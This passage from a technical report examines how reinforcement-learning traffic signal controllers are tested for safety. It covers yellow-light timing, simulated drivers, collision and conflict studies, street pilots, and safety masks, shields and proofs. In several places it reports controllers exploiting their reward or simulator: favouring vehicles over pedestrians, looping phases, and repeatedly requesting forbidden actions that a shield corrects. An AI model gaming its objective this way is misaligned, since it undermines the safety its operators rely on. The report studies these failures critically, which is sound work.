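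Other settings let drivers run a red light for a short time after it appears, or drive on at yellow. The yellow-light setting should also make more cars speed up to get past the light, according to a 2025 reply in the sumo-user mailing list's *GLOSA Parameters*. A separate tool can generate a mix of vehicle types, each with its own braking rate. Researchers can therefore simulate slower or gentler drivers, but both traffic-light settings are off by default, and the default driver model is not EIDM.

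The commercial simulator Vissim comes closer to the field data in one respect. PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter Signal Control* describes an option that gives each vehicle a probability of stopping at yellow, so two cars in the same position can make different choices, as they do on the road. Vissim also has a distribution of reaction times, but it applies to the start of green. Better driver models could help a controller preserve the safety margin if the researcher turns them on and sets them from measurements of real drivers.

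### How research software sets the yellow

Most recent controllers cannot change the length of the yellow, so the researcher either sets it or leaves the default. The Kuwait study uses 3 seconds for the learned controller and for both conventional controllers it is compared with. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, simulate a grid of nine junctions based on central Athens and use 5 seconds for yellow and red clearance together. If traffic there approaches at 50 km/h, the standard driver needs 3.3 seconds of yellow, which leaves at most 1.7 seconds for red clearance.

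Public software often has shorter settings. SUMO-RL, an open-source package that connects SUMO to learning programs, has a default yellow of 2 seconds, a minimum green of 5 seconds and a decision every 5 seconds, according to its *Sumo Environment*. SUMO-RL's *Traffic Signal* says the package does not support all-red phases, though they should be easy to add. Hugging Face's *SUMO-RL Environment*, which documents a version for the OpenEnv framework, keeps the 2-second yellow. Its default reward is the reduction in total waiting time, so the controller is not penalized for hard braking. The sample configuration in OpenDILab's *Reinforcement Learning Environments* sets a 3-second yellow.

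None of these settings depends on the approach speed. SUMO itself would compute a longer yellow for a faster road, but SUMO-RL uses 2 seconds on any road unless the user enters another value. The next table gives the highest speed at which each yellow is long enough, found by solving the kinematic equation for speed.

| Yellow | American standard driver | SUMO default, 1 s step | SUMO default, 0.1 s step |
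|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 22 km/h | 32 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 3 s | 44 km/h | 65 km/h | 94 km/h |
| 4 s | 66 km/h | 97 km/h | 126 km/h |

A 2-second yellow on a 50 km/h road leaves the standard driver with a dilemma zone of about 18 metres. With a 1-second step, SUMO's default car has a dilemma zone of about 7 metres, so a researcher who looked at the braking data might notice the problem. With a 0.1-second step, the zone disappears and the simulation runs smoothly with a yellow that would be far too short on a real road.

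The 2-second yellow is only a default in research software, and anyone installing a controller would have to replace it with a yellow that meets local rules. But lengthening the yellow after training would change the problem the controller had learned to solve, because each change of phase would take longer than it did in training.

### Does a fixed yellow make the driver model irrelevant?

Simple driver models are defensible if the controller cannot change the length of the yellow, because it then cannot exploit simulated drivers who need less yellow time than real ones. Engineers can set the yellow for real people and let the learning program control only the green. The Kuwait study takes this approach, with greens of 15 to 60 seconds, and says it keeps the signal's operation realistic.

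The defence works for the length of the yellow if the fixed value is right. It also means a study of average delay doesn't need a perfect model of braking. But the controller still sets when the green ends, and it learns the consequences from the simulated drivers.

Pei and colleagues give their controllers more freedom than the Kuwait study does. Every second, the controller at each junction may choose any of eight phases. The paper says the fixed 5-second interval enforces safety by keeping vehicles leaving the junction from meeting newly released cross traffic. That addresses crossing conflicts, but not whether an approaching driver had room to stop. The controller receives the distance and speed of the two nearest vehicles in each movement, which is some of the information it would need to avoid showing drivers a yellow when stopping would be difficult. Its reward includes average speed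 and queues but no term for braking.

For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 40 metres from the line, or 2.9 seconds away, when a 3.3-second yellow begins. SUMO's default car can stop, whether the simulation step is 1 second or 0.1 seconds. The standard driver would have to brake at 3.7 m/s², which is harder than the standard rate. In the field data, only 18% of drivers 3 seconds away stopped, so the simulated car stops where most real drivers would go through.

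This error may make the controller less likely to end a green in front of an approaching car. Stopping the car adds delay, so the simulation overestimates the delay caused by ending the green, which favors waiting.

The errors in how cars follow each other are less favorable. SUMO's documentation says its default model lets vehicles drive as fast as possible while "maintaining perfect safety". If the car in front brakes within its ordinary limits, the one behind can always stop in time. On a real road, the driver behind may have decided to go through the yellow when the car in front brakes. In the earlier example of a lane with 600 vehicles an hour, two or more cars were in the indecision zone at about 9% of yellows. With SUMO's default drivers, those yellows cause delay but almost no risk, even if the controller makes them three times as frequent.

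The simulated driver also has no expectations. It responds the same way to a yellow after 5 seconds of green as to one after 50, and an unusual phase order doesn't affect its response. If such changes slowed real drivers' reactions, the simulation would not show it.

Reaction time also matters at the start of green. By default, SUMO adds no extra delay when a stopped car gets a green. With a 1-second simulation step, the first car still takes about a second to respond, close to the 1.1 seconds that McGee and colleagues measured. With a 0.1-second step, it starts almost at once, so the simulation leaves out nearly a second of lost time in every phase.

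That error encourages frequent switching. If the simulation omits 2 of the 10 seconds of lost time in the earlier two-phase example, Webster's formula gives a cycle of 68 seconds instead of 80. A controller that learned the shorter cycle would show each approach about 53 yellows an hour instead of 45, an increase of 18%, even if every yellow were the correct length.

Testing a controller on different kinds of drivers would show how much its behavior depends on these assumptions. The two studies that most emphasize robustness vary the traffic instead. The Kuwait study raises and lowers demand by 15% and tests a controller trained on weekday traffic with weekend traffic. Pei and colleagues retrain their controllers on difficult mixtures of eight demand patterns, which shortens queues by 21 to 69%. Both studies show that the controllers can cope with changes in how many cars arrive and where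 they are going, but the simulated drivers react and brake the same way throughout.

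## How safe have learned signal controllers proved in tests and on streets?

SUMO's default simulated drivers rarely crash inside a junction, even when the signal is badly run. So in *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) raised the probability that a driver would ignore conflicting vehicles in the junction, then counted the collisions under different controllers.

They ran the tests at two simulated junctions. One was invented, with four approaches and twelve movements, and the other copied a junction on Bachemer Strasse in Cologne, with eight approach lanes and real traffic flows. Both had permitted left turns, in which drivers turn through gaps in the oncoming traffic. In a protected left turn, oncoming traffic has a red light.

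The basic learned controller received the position and speed of nearby vehicles, and its reward depended only on waiting time. One version kept the phases in a fixed order and adjusted their lengths, while another could choose any phase at each decision.

### Adding safety rules to a learned controller

Du and colleagues took their safety rules from federal guidelines on left turns. Under one rule, a permitted left turn is unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 mph. The researchers tried adding the rules to four parts of the learning program.

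The simplest place to apply the rules was the action. The controller chose a phase as usual, and a separate checker, called a shield, corrected any choice that broke a rule, for example by turning a permitted left-turn signal red. Du and colleagues also put the rules into the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by adding a term for how far the controller's preferences were from the safe choice. They used the same gap as a penalty in the reward. Finally, they added the output of the rules to the state. They had to combine this with a change to the loss or the reward, because otherwise the controller would have had no reason to use the new input.

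In the main experiments, the shield cut collisions by 94% at the invented junction and 86% at the Cologne junction, compared with the controller that minimized only waiting time. Putting the rules in the reward cut collisions by 99% at the invented junction. The extra input did not seem to help.

The table comes from another experiment at the invented junction, in which the controller could choose phases in any order. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

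| Controller | Collisions per run | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, delay only | 24.5 | 10.66 |
| Fixed timing | 7.0 | 27.38 |
| SafeLight, rules in the reward | 0.0 | 16.60 |
| SafeLight, shield | 0.2 | 16.57 |
| SafeLight, rules in the loss | 3.8 | 13.07 |
| Weighted reward for delay and safety | 0.8 | 20.02 |
| Separate value estimates for delay and safety | 7.3 | 25.47 |

The delay-only controller had 61% less delay than fixed timing but three and a half times as many collisions. The best SafeLight version had no collisions and 39% less delay than fixed timing, though its delay was 56% higher than the delay-only controller's.

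Some of the difference may come from the learning algorithm, because the delay-only row is labelled with the one used in the main experiments, while the SafeLight versions use another. The reductions of 86 to 99% in the main experiments do not have this problem. The table also does not show that rules in the reward are safer than a shield. An average of 0.2 means two collisions in ten runs, and a controller with a true average of 0.3 would have about a 5% chance of having no collisions in ten runs.

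### Phase order and the last collisions

Collisions generally increased when the controller could choose phases in any order. Du and colleagues give this increase as one reason why most real signals follow a regular cycle. More frequent signal changes or more awkward combinations of movements are more likely causes than surprise, which can't affect SUMO's simulated drivers because they have no expectations. If an unfamiliar order also slowed real drivers' reactions, that would add to the increase seen in the simulation.

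By design, the shield should have prevented every collision, so the researchers replayed those that still occurred and found two kinds. In one, a driver turning left entered on green while an oncoming driver entered on yellow. In the other, a car that entered on yellow was still in the junction when the light turned red, and it collided with an opposing vehicle.

Both kinds involve a yellow light. The shield's rules covered which traffic movements could run at the same time, but not how long drivers need to stop or to clear the junction. Du and colleagues suggest later versions could add rules for yellow and red timing. A longer red clearance would probably have prevented some of the second kind.

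Staged collisions are a good way to compare controllers. Ten runs produced about 245 collisions under the delay-only controller and 70 under fixed timing, a difference too large to be due to chance. Drivers were equally careless under both controllers, but the delay-only controller created many more occasions for one car to hit another.

The collision counts depend on how careless the researchers made the simulated drivers, so they are not estimates of real crash rates. They also cover only one kind of mistake, ignoring other cars in the junction, which causes turning and right-angle crashes but not the rear-end crashes that a badly timed yellow can also cause. Every simulated car braked at the same rate, so a controller could have used up much of the allowance for slow or gentle drivers without adding to the count.

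### Near misses and predicted crashes

Other researchers count near misses, which engineers call traffic conflicts. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Conflicts are far more common than crashes, so counting them gives results sooner.

Essa (2021), in *Real-time Safety and Mobility Optimization of Traffic Signals in a Connected-vehicle Environment*, describes a learned controller that he developed with Tarek Sayed at the University of British Columbia. They first used video of real junctions to relate conflicts to traffic conditions in each signal cycle. One version of the model gives the expected number of conflicts as:

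Y = V^1.239 × exp(−1.624 + 0.294A − 0.828P + 0.119S)

V is the traffic volume. A is the shock wave area, which grows with the queue's length and duration, and S is the speed at which the queue spreads back along the road. P is the platoon ratio, which is higher when more cars arrive during green. With the other inputs fixed, doubling the volume multiplies the expected conflicts by about 2.4, and raising the platoon ratio by 0.5 cuts them by about a third.

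The controller's reward was the negative of the total predicted conflicts across all lanes. At each decision, it either extended the green or switched to another phase. Essa compared it with detector-based control in simulations of two real junctions from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m.

| Change compared with detector-based control | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic conflicts | −49% | −37% |
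| Total delay | −12% | −23% |
| Number of stops | −47% | −27% |
| Longest queue | −23% | −17% |

Delay fell even though the reward did not include it. The large drop in stops may explain this, since a car that doesn't stop loses no time and gives the driver behind less reason to brake. This supports the earlier argument that a controller with good information about approaching cars can reduce both delay and difficult stops. Essa also found that the method worked when only a minority of cars reported their positions.

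The size of the safety gain is less certain, because the same model supplied the training reward and scored the results. Checked against 54 hours of video from six approaches, the procedure's predictions were off by an average of 19% after calibration, compared with 55% for an older method. But the video showed ordinary signals, and a controller trained to minimize the model's output may find conditions in which the model is less accurate, as the merging-car program did with average speed.

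The model would also miss some ways a controller could use up the safety margin. It has no input for the length of the yellow or where cars are when the yellow begins, so if a shorter yellow left the queues and arrivals unchanged, the predicted number of conflicts would stay the same. The procedure predicts only rear-end conflicts. The future work Essa lists includes covering other types of conflict and other road users, and estimating crashes from conflicts.

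The US Department of Transportation's *Real-Time Crash-Risk Optimization at Signalized Intersections* (2023) summarizes a later study that took up that conversion. The reward for its learned controller came from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the most severe events on record, here conflicts, to estimate the chance of worse ones, here crashes. The researchers tested the controller with 2012 traffic video from British Columbia. The estimate is closer to what people care about, but it depends on crashes following the same pattern as near misses.

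Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections*, used a crash-prediction model instead, at a simulated junction based on real traffic data. Their controller improved traffic flow and predicted safety compared with the local agency's signal timing. They also extracted simple rules from its behavior that ordinary controllers could use. These rules may be the more practical result, because an engineer can check them before installing them.

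Du and colleagues object that crash prediction needs detailed crash records, which most roads don't have. They also tested their own version of Gong and colleagues' learning method, which has separate value estimates for delay and safety. It had 7.3 collisions per run, about the same as fixed timing. The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, since Gong and colleagues measured predicted crashes and Du and colleagues counted staged collisions, but they show how much a controller's safety score can depend on the measure.

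In *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model (RECOSAM)*, Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025) proposed predicting crash risk as a cost. This puts risk in units that a controller can weigh against delay. But a large enough reduction in delay could then justify any given increase in risk, unless a separate rule limits the risk.

### When traffic and drivers change

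Most safety comparisons train and test controllers on the same kind of traffic. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller on some traffic patterns and tested it on others. Their baseline was detector-based control, which they describe as the prevailing practice, with timings they optimized separately for each test pattern.

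The junction was hypothetical, with eight phases and separate signals for left turns. On a traffic pattern that the learned controller had seen in training, average delay was 11 to 32% lower than under detector-based control, depending on the movement. Both controllers used the same minimum green times and yellow and red clearance intervals, so the reduction did not come from shortening them.

Kwesiga and colleagues then tested their controllers on a very different traffic pattern. A controller trained on only one pattern did worse than detector-based control for some of the heaviest traffic. One trained on three patterns did better than detector-based control for most movements, but slightly worse for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour. The reward was based on the total delay of all vehicles, so delays to the few drivers making a rare movement had little effect on it.

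The study measured delay, not safety. The controller received only the number of vehicles in each lane and the time since each green began, so it could not directly detect whether a car was in the indecision zone. A fair safety comparison would count the cars in the zone when each controller turned the light yellow, and measure how hard their drivers would have had to brake to stop.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulation and tested them in another that stood in for the real world. They varied driver behavior as well as traffic signals and sensors. The benchmark covers ten road networks based on places in the United States, Germany and China. For the driver tests, they trained in CityFlow, tested in SUMO, and changed how cars followed each other to represent light or heavy loads, rain and snow.

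Performance fell when the simulated conditions changed, and it fell most when the controller's choice took effect after a delay of 20 to 60 seconds. Such a delay would matter for drivers facing a yellow even if travel times stayed acceptable, because the controller could decide to end a green while the indecision zone was empty, and different cars would be in it by the time the light changed.

The main results for changed driver behavior are travel times, which show whether traffic kept moving in simulated rain but not whether drivers could stop. The benchmark considers safety in a test with a hidden objective. Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on their usual rewards, then scored them on a combination of measures weighted toward efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. These measures could include time-to-collision conflicts, which the training simulator could not calculate.

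In every network and setting, the controllers scored worse than one trained directly on the hidden objective. The researchers tried three ways to close the gap, but the only one that helped was estimating the hidden weights from the total scores of test runs and retraining the controller. An agency that cares about conflicts therefore can't assume a controller trained on delay will handle them well, although the combined score doesn't show how much of the shortfall was in safety.

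On the four American networks, Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers to switch freely between phases, then imposed standard American sequence rules only during testing. Some versions of the rules blocked about 43% of the possible switches, and the signal held its current phase when the controller selected a blocked one. The increase in travel time was among the smallest in the benchmark. This is encouraging for regulation because keeping to an order that drivers recognize may add little travel time, at least on the networks they tested.

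Other recent work reports large gains with yellow lights that would be too short on a street. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, 2026) found that learned controllers could handle a much wider range of traffic volumes than MaxPressure, a conventional method that chooses phases by comparing queues. The simulated cars traveled at up to 50 km/h and the yellow lasted 2 seconds, while the driver assumed in American standards needs 3.3 seconds at that speed. In one test of 13 junctions in a row, up to 57% of cars passed through all of them without stopping, but this figure doesn't distinguish cars that passed on green from cars that passed on yellow.

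### Tests at real junctions

In 2022, Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no city had deployed a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning. Many cities have since announced "AI traffic lights", a term that can mean AI that runs the signal, recognizes people and vehicles in camera images, or suggests timings to an engineer. A learned controller could use up a safety margin by its own decisions only if it runs the signal.

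Some projects combine the logic or hardware of real signal controllers with simulated traffic. One group built LemgoRL, a simulation of a real junction that includes the logic of the controller in use there. The same group has worked on letting a learned controller request only permitted signal programs. Al Rafi and colleagues also describe tests in which a commercial signal controller carries out the commands in simulated traffic. Such tests can reveal delays and rejected commands, but the drivers are no more realistic than in a software-only simulation.

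The City of Moreton Bay, near Brisbane, announced a trial of AI-powered traffic signals at the junction of Moreton Parade and Paper Avenue in Petrie (*Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling*, 2026). According to the motoring organization NRMA, the A$170,000 project was due to start later in 2026 and run until 2029. The car magazine WhichCar reports that the system comes from the Austrian company SWARCO, already operates in Denmark, and uses cameras and algorithms to adjust signal timing to demand.

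Those descriptions would also fit a conventional optimizer with learned image recognition, so they don't establish whether the controller itself is learned. GovTech Review's *City of Moreton Bay to pilot AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) explains that Australian signals have followed a predetermined sequence and grouping of lights since the 1980s, and that the new hardware departs from this. That would give the controller much the same freedom that raised collisions in Du and colleagues' simulations. The result may not apply in Petrie, because the system there can detect cyclists and pedestrians and may have safeguards that the simulated controllers lacked. But it is a good reason to measure how drivers respond to the new sequences.

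The council's announcement emphasizes shorter waits, smoother traffic and priority for buses and cyclists. Serious crashes are too rare for a trial of up to three years at one junction to measure a change in them, but the trial could use the same kind of cameras that detect the traffic to measure hard braking and how often vehicles enter on red.

Brisbane plans a six-month pilot of AI traffic lights at 15 junctions. Inside Local Government's *Australian-first AI traffic lights signal new era for Brisbane drivers* reports that the technology will connect to SCATS, the adaptive system that already runs the city's signals. The advertised benefits include up to 12% fewer rear-end crashes and up to 18% fewer red-light violations, but these figures are not results from the pilot.

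The pilot could check the claim about red-light entries much more easily than the one about rear-end crashes. If the 15 junctions normally have 30 rear-end crashes in six months, a 12% reduction would be three or four crashes, while chance alone typically moves the total by five or six. Red-light entries are far more common. In Bonneson and colleagues' model, an ordinary approach has two an hour, and at that rate engineers could detect an 18% change within a few weeks.

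A project in South Australia is harder to judge. The SA Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money* lists an AI system for "Clearance and Green Time reallocation", which detects queues and gives them more green time. "Clearance" may only mean clearing the queue, but if it means the clearance interval between phases, the system would take time directly from the safety margin. Another part of the program would lengthen the walk signal, usually five seconds, when more people are waiting to cross.

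### Street results, but not from learned controllers

The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports that 34% fewer people stepped out on the flashing red signal at a crossing in Manly, Sydney, after the state installed thermal cameras, AI data processing and adaptive lights. The AI there detects crowds from ferries and buses, so the result is not evidence about a learned controller. But it shows that a street trial can measure how people behave at the end of a green signal as well as how long they wait.

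Queensland's Hold the Red system also uses detection to protect people, and it does not need to learn anything about delay to do so. It lengthens the red clearance, holding the opposing signals on red, only when its radar detects a likely red-light runner. Aspley News' *Success of ‘Hold the Red’ Trial Prompts Expansion to Enhance Road Safety* reports that an evaluation by a Queensland road-safety research center put the potential reduction in red-light crashes at about 33%, with only slight delays to traffic.

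Google's Green Light program uses AI and Google Maps data to suggest changes to signal timing, and local engineers decide whether to apply them. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes a test at five junctions in Seattle. Greater Manchester's transport authority has also run a pilot, as Speare-Cole reports in *Google to trial AI in UK traffic light systems*. In Quebec City, one suggestion was to reduce the gap between two neighboring signals by 15 seconds, according to Global News.

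A change like the one in Quebec City affects when groups of cars reach the next junction, so it can alter how many face a yellow, but it doesn't shorten the yellow. An engineer also has a chance to notice a bad suggestion before it affects any driver. The published benefits concern stopping and traffic flow, so they provide little evidence about whether drivers find the yellows easier.

Pittsburgh's Surtrac system adjusts signals in real time. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) cites a pilot that cut travel time by 25% and waiting by 40%, but it cites no crash figures. The city was using Surtrac well before Chen and colleagues wrote that no reinforcement-learning controller was in use, so they evidently did not count it as one.

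The closest long-run evidence should come from older adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT, which cities have used for decades. Gong and colleagues report that the effect of adaptive systems on safety varies by implementation. The US Department of Transportation's *More efficient adaptive signal timing settings* (2020) reports that in simulations, a newer system called Kadence did not always produce fewer conflicts than timings that engineers had optimized in advance. Both findings count against assuming that a signal becomes safer whenever it responds better to traffic.

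Even a good crash record for SCATS and SCOOT would apply only partly to learned controllers. These two systems adjust cycle length, each phase's share of green and the coordination between junctions, using traffic models and rules that engineers wrote. Drivers usually still see a familiar sequence, but many learned controllers in simulation studies can choose a different phase every few seconds.

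## Can the timing rules be enforced as limits the controller cannot cross?

A learned controller can change the phase every few seconds without controlling the yellow. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) describes a controller that only selects the next phase, designed for a simulated copy of a junction in the German town of Lemgo. Separate software converts that selection into lamp colors, including the yellow and red between greens. Traffic engineers calculate beforehand how long the yellow and red last, based on the speed limit, the types of road user and the layout of the junction.

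The simplest way to enforce the yellow and red clearance times is to prevent the controller from changing them. Designers can also remove options that break the rules before the controller chooses, correct its choices afterwards, or rely on a device in the signal cabinet that monitors the lamps.

Fixing the intervals only slightly limits how much the controller can reduce delay, because it rules out only the savings from shortening them. Learned controllers have cut delay sharply in simulation with the intervals fixed. The software can store a separate value for each approach, such as 4.3 seconds for a 45 mph approach and 3.6 seconds for a 35 mph one, and the controller then learns in training that some changes take longer than others.

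The rules for minimum green time and the allowed order of phases need a different kind of limit, because a fixed yellow time does not constrain either one.

### Filtering choices in advance

Müller and Sabatelli used an action mask, a filter that removes forbidden choices before the controller selects one. Their junction has eight phases. Phase 1 shows red to everyone. Traffic from the west can go in phases 2 to 5, and traffic from the east in phases 2 and 3. Traffic from the north can go in phases 6 to 8, and traffic from the south in phases 6 and 7. Pedestrians can cross one pair of roads in phase 2 and the other pair in phase 6.

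The researchers drew the phases as a graph, with an arrow for every permitted change and an arrow from each phase back to itself for staying put. A safety function f gives an arrow the value 1 if the signal may follow it at that moment and 0 if it may not. The function takes into account which phases the signal has shown and how long each one lasted, so it can enforce minimum and maximum times as well as an order. The mask has one entry for each phase i:

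mᵢ = f(1→i) or f(2→i) or … or f(8→i)

The entry is 1 if at least one open arrow leads to phase i. The software sets the probability of every other phase to zero, and the controller chooses from the remaining phases.

In phase 2, for example, east-west traffic has a green light and pedestrians are crossing. Phase 3 is the same without the pedestrians. The signal must stay in phase 2 for at least 10 seconds before moving to phase 3, so that people can finish crossing. Suppose phase 2 has been on for 7 seconds and the controller assigns probabilities of 0.7 to phase 3 and 0.3 to phase 2. The arrow from 2 to 3 still has the value 0, so the controller must stay in phase 2. The 10 seconds is an implicit margin, because the mask contains the number but not the walking speed or the width of the road.

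When the signal changes from east-west to north-south traffic, it goes through phase 1, where everyone has red. It must stay in phase 1 for more than 6 seconds before the north-south green, so that the last cars can leave the junction.

### A loop that broke no rule

During training, the controllers sometimes went from phase 3 to phase 1 and then back to phase 3. The east-west queue had cleared, so the controller started to change to north-south traffic. While it waited in the all-red phase, more cars arrived from the east and west, and it gave them the green again. East-west drivers saw green, yellow, red and then green, without north-south drivers getting a green in between.

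Müller and Sabatelli accept that this may have been the best way to maximize the reward. The graph allowed it because no conflicting streams had green at the same time and every interval was long enough. But each loop lets no cross traffic through and adds a yellow, so more drivers have to decide whether to stop.

The researchers wrote a second mask by hand to forbid such patterns, and the controller can choose a phase only if both masks allow it. They call this mask psychological and justify it with research linking driver stress to safety. Their experiment could measure how much the mask reduced traffic performance but not whether it helped drivers, because SUMO's simulated drivers feel no stress and have no expectations.

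They compared the two versions with their own earlier design, in which a safety layer checked each request after the controller made it. If the request was illegal, the layer kept the current phase, or moved on if that phase had reached its maximum time. They trained each version five times and ran each trained controller through ten simulations based on an afternoon rush hour. In the table, rewards closer to zero are better, and the times are averages for the best three controllers of each version.

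| Version | Reward, best three | Reward, all five | Longest vehicle wait at red | Travel time | Longest pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | −749.1 | −962.5 | 62.2 s | 53.1 s | 14.1 s |
| Safety mask | −707.1 | −720.7 | 53.3 s | 50.5 s | 18.7 s |
| Safety mask and second mask | −749.6 | −756.9 | 58.4 s | 51.4 s | 14.8 s |

The safety mask produced the best results for vehicles, but pedestrians waited about a third longer than with the safety layer. The reward weights a second of vehicle waiting four times as heavily as a second of pedestrian waiting, so optimizing it more effectively tends to favor vehicles. The mask guaranteed pedestrians their 10 seconds to cross but did not limit how long they waited first.

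Adding the second mask made the reward about 6% worse and the average trip 0.9 seconds longer, which is a small loss if the loop does bother drivers. The mask also brought the pedestrian wait most of the way back down, but each average covers only three controllers, so this may be due to chance.

The safety layer's main weakness is that two of its five training runs got stuck with much worse rewards, which the best-three figures leave out. None of the ten runs with masks got stuck. Müller and Sabatelli think masks help because they leave the controller fewer choices to explore. But these runs are thin evidence that masks make training more reliable, because if the two failures had nothing to do with the method, both would still fall among the five safety-layer runs about one time in ten.

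### Correcting choices afterwards

The earlier safety layer was a simple shield, like the one Du and colleagues used in SafeLight. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed how to build a shield automatically from a written rule. They also use "shield" for filters that act in advance.

They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at each step in time. One of their examples is a water tank whose valve has to keep each setting for at least 3 seconds, to limit wear. A rule for a 3-second yellow has the same form:

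G((green ∧ X yellow) → (XX yellow ∧ XXX yellow))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If each step lasts one second, the formula requires that whenever yellow follows green, it stays on for two more steps, for a total of 3 seconds. A 4.3-second yellow would need shorter steps and a longer formula of the same kind.

A shield must also account for what could happen after each action. The tank holds 100 liters and must never overflow. Up to 2 liters a second flow in while the valve is open, and at worst nothing flows out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for 3 seconds, which could let in 6 liters, so the shield blocks the controller from opening it when the tank contains more than 93. To find such limits, the software treats the problem as a game against the environment. It works out every state from which the controller can keep to the rules whatever the environment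 does, and blocks only the actions that could lead out of those states. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, simulated robots, a simulated car and a video game, but not on traffic signals. The shielded programs kept to the rules and did at least as well as unshielded ones, often learning faster. This differs from the Lemgo result and shows that correcting choices afterwards need not harm learning. One possible reason for the difference is that some of their programs ranked several actions, and the shield took the highest-ranked safe one instead of a fixed default.

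The guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment, such as a maximum inflow of 2 liters a second. If the real inflow exceeds that, the tank may overflow even with the shield running. The shield then stops restricting the controller altogether, because the method counts any violation of these assumptions as a win for the controller.

A shield can enforce a minimum yellow time without a model of drivers, because the length of the yellow depends only on the signal. Enforcing a rule against ending the green when a driver could not stop comfortably would require a model of reaction times and braking. If that model assumed that everyone brakes at 10 ft/s² or more, the shield's guarantee would not cover the many drivers who brake more gently.

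### What controllers ask for behind a shield

A shield has to stay in place after training because the controller may never learn the rule the shield enforces. *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig, 2024) shows in an experiment how heavily a controller can depend on a shield. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places, and a step can occur only if the places it draws from contain enough tokens. Engineers use these nets to describe industrial processes, and software can check the nets' properties.

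The net for the four-way junction has a red place and a green place for each pair of lanes, and a shared place called Safe. A pair of lanes can turn green only if the Safe place is free, so two pairs can never be green together. One type of controller used the net while learning and chose only from the permitted actions. The other could choose any action, but software replaced forbidden ones with a neutral action.

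After 15 million training steps, the two best controllers that were free to choose any action still requested a forbidden one 35% and 39% of the time on average. Training did little to discourage this, because rewards depended only on waiting time and the software corrected every forbidden request without a penalty. The controllers that used the net never requested a forbidden action. Their average waits were also slightly shorter, at 6.6 and 6.9 time units compared with 7.2 and 7.6.

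Two conventional controllers had average waits of 17.2 and 24.5, but they were weak baselines. Their simulations ended after an average of 133 and 395 of a possible 1,000 steps, while those of the learned controllers nearly always ran to the end.

The net contains only red and green, so the result shows that the method can prevent conflicting greens but not that it can enforce a yellow. Sachweh and colleagues suggest timed nets as a later step, and such a net could include a minimum yellow in the same diagram.

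Newer work on shields mostly tries to make them less dependent on a known model. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) applied shields to simulated traffic lights and updated the model while the signals ran, but the goal was to keep traffic moving after an accident. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees during training and use, provided the problem has finitely many states and the designer already knows how actions affect safety. *RECREG* (2026) can work without an explicit model by learning to estimate how safe each action is. Learning from experience would be a poor way to set a minimum yellow, which engineers can write down. It may be more useful for rules about where cars are when the green ends, though the program would then need experience of real drivers, not simulated ones.

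### A proof about yellow lights

Formal verification goes further than testing because a proof covers every case the model allows. *Formal Modelling and Verification of the Traffic Light Control System Design* (Kamput and Dechsupa, 2023) applies it to the messages that keep neighboring signals synchronized, and *Safe Intersections* (Loos and Platzer, 2011) applies it to the yellow light.

They modeled two crossing lanes with one automated car on each. The signal receives each car's position and speed at least once every ε seconds, and each car learns the color of the light at least as often. A car can accelerate at up to A and brake at B. The light may turn from yellow to red only if the car has already passed it or is at a distance d that satisfies:

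d > v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

The right-hand side is the distance a car covers if it does not detect the yellow for ε seconds, accelerates as hard as it can during that time, and then brakes to a stop. If the car holds its speed during the delay, A is zero and the expression becomes vε + v²/(2B). This is the stopping distance that Gazis and colleagues used in 1960, with the communication delay in place of the driver's reaction time. At 45 mph, with a 1-second delay and braking at 10 ft/s², the distance is 284 feet. If the car accelerates at 5 ft/s² during the delay, it is about 321 feet.

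If this condition holds and an automated car always brakes for yellow and red, the car can never be in the junction on red. People had to supply nine of the 4,142 steps in the proof for a single lane, and the software found the rest. For two lanes, Loos and Platzer also proved that at least one of the lights is always red, so the cars cannot collide.

The proof assumes that sensors are accurate, brakes act instantly, and cars have no length, simplifications that Loos and Platzer list in their conference slides. More important for ordinary roads, it also requires a maximum delay and a guaranteed braking rate. An engineer can specify both for an automated car, but human drivers have no such limits, so the proof will not cover some drivers whatever values the engineer chooses.

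The condition also lets the light go from green to red with almost no yellow when no car is near, which a human-centered rule would not allow. Loos and Platzer see this as a gain in efficiency, and it is one for cars that report their positions reliably. But the MUTCD does not allow the yellow to vary from cycle to cycle, and a driver or cyclist the system had failed to detect would get hardly any warning.

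### The monitor in the cabinet

Masks, shields and proofs apply to the software that decides what the signal should do. The signal monitor, which long predates learned controllers, is a separate device that checks what the lamps receive. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) standard *Traffic Control Systems* (1989) defines a conflict monitor as a device that continually checks for conflicting signals and responds to them. Later monitors check for more than conflicts.

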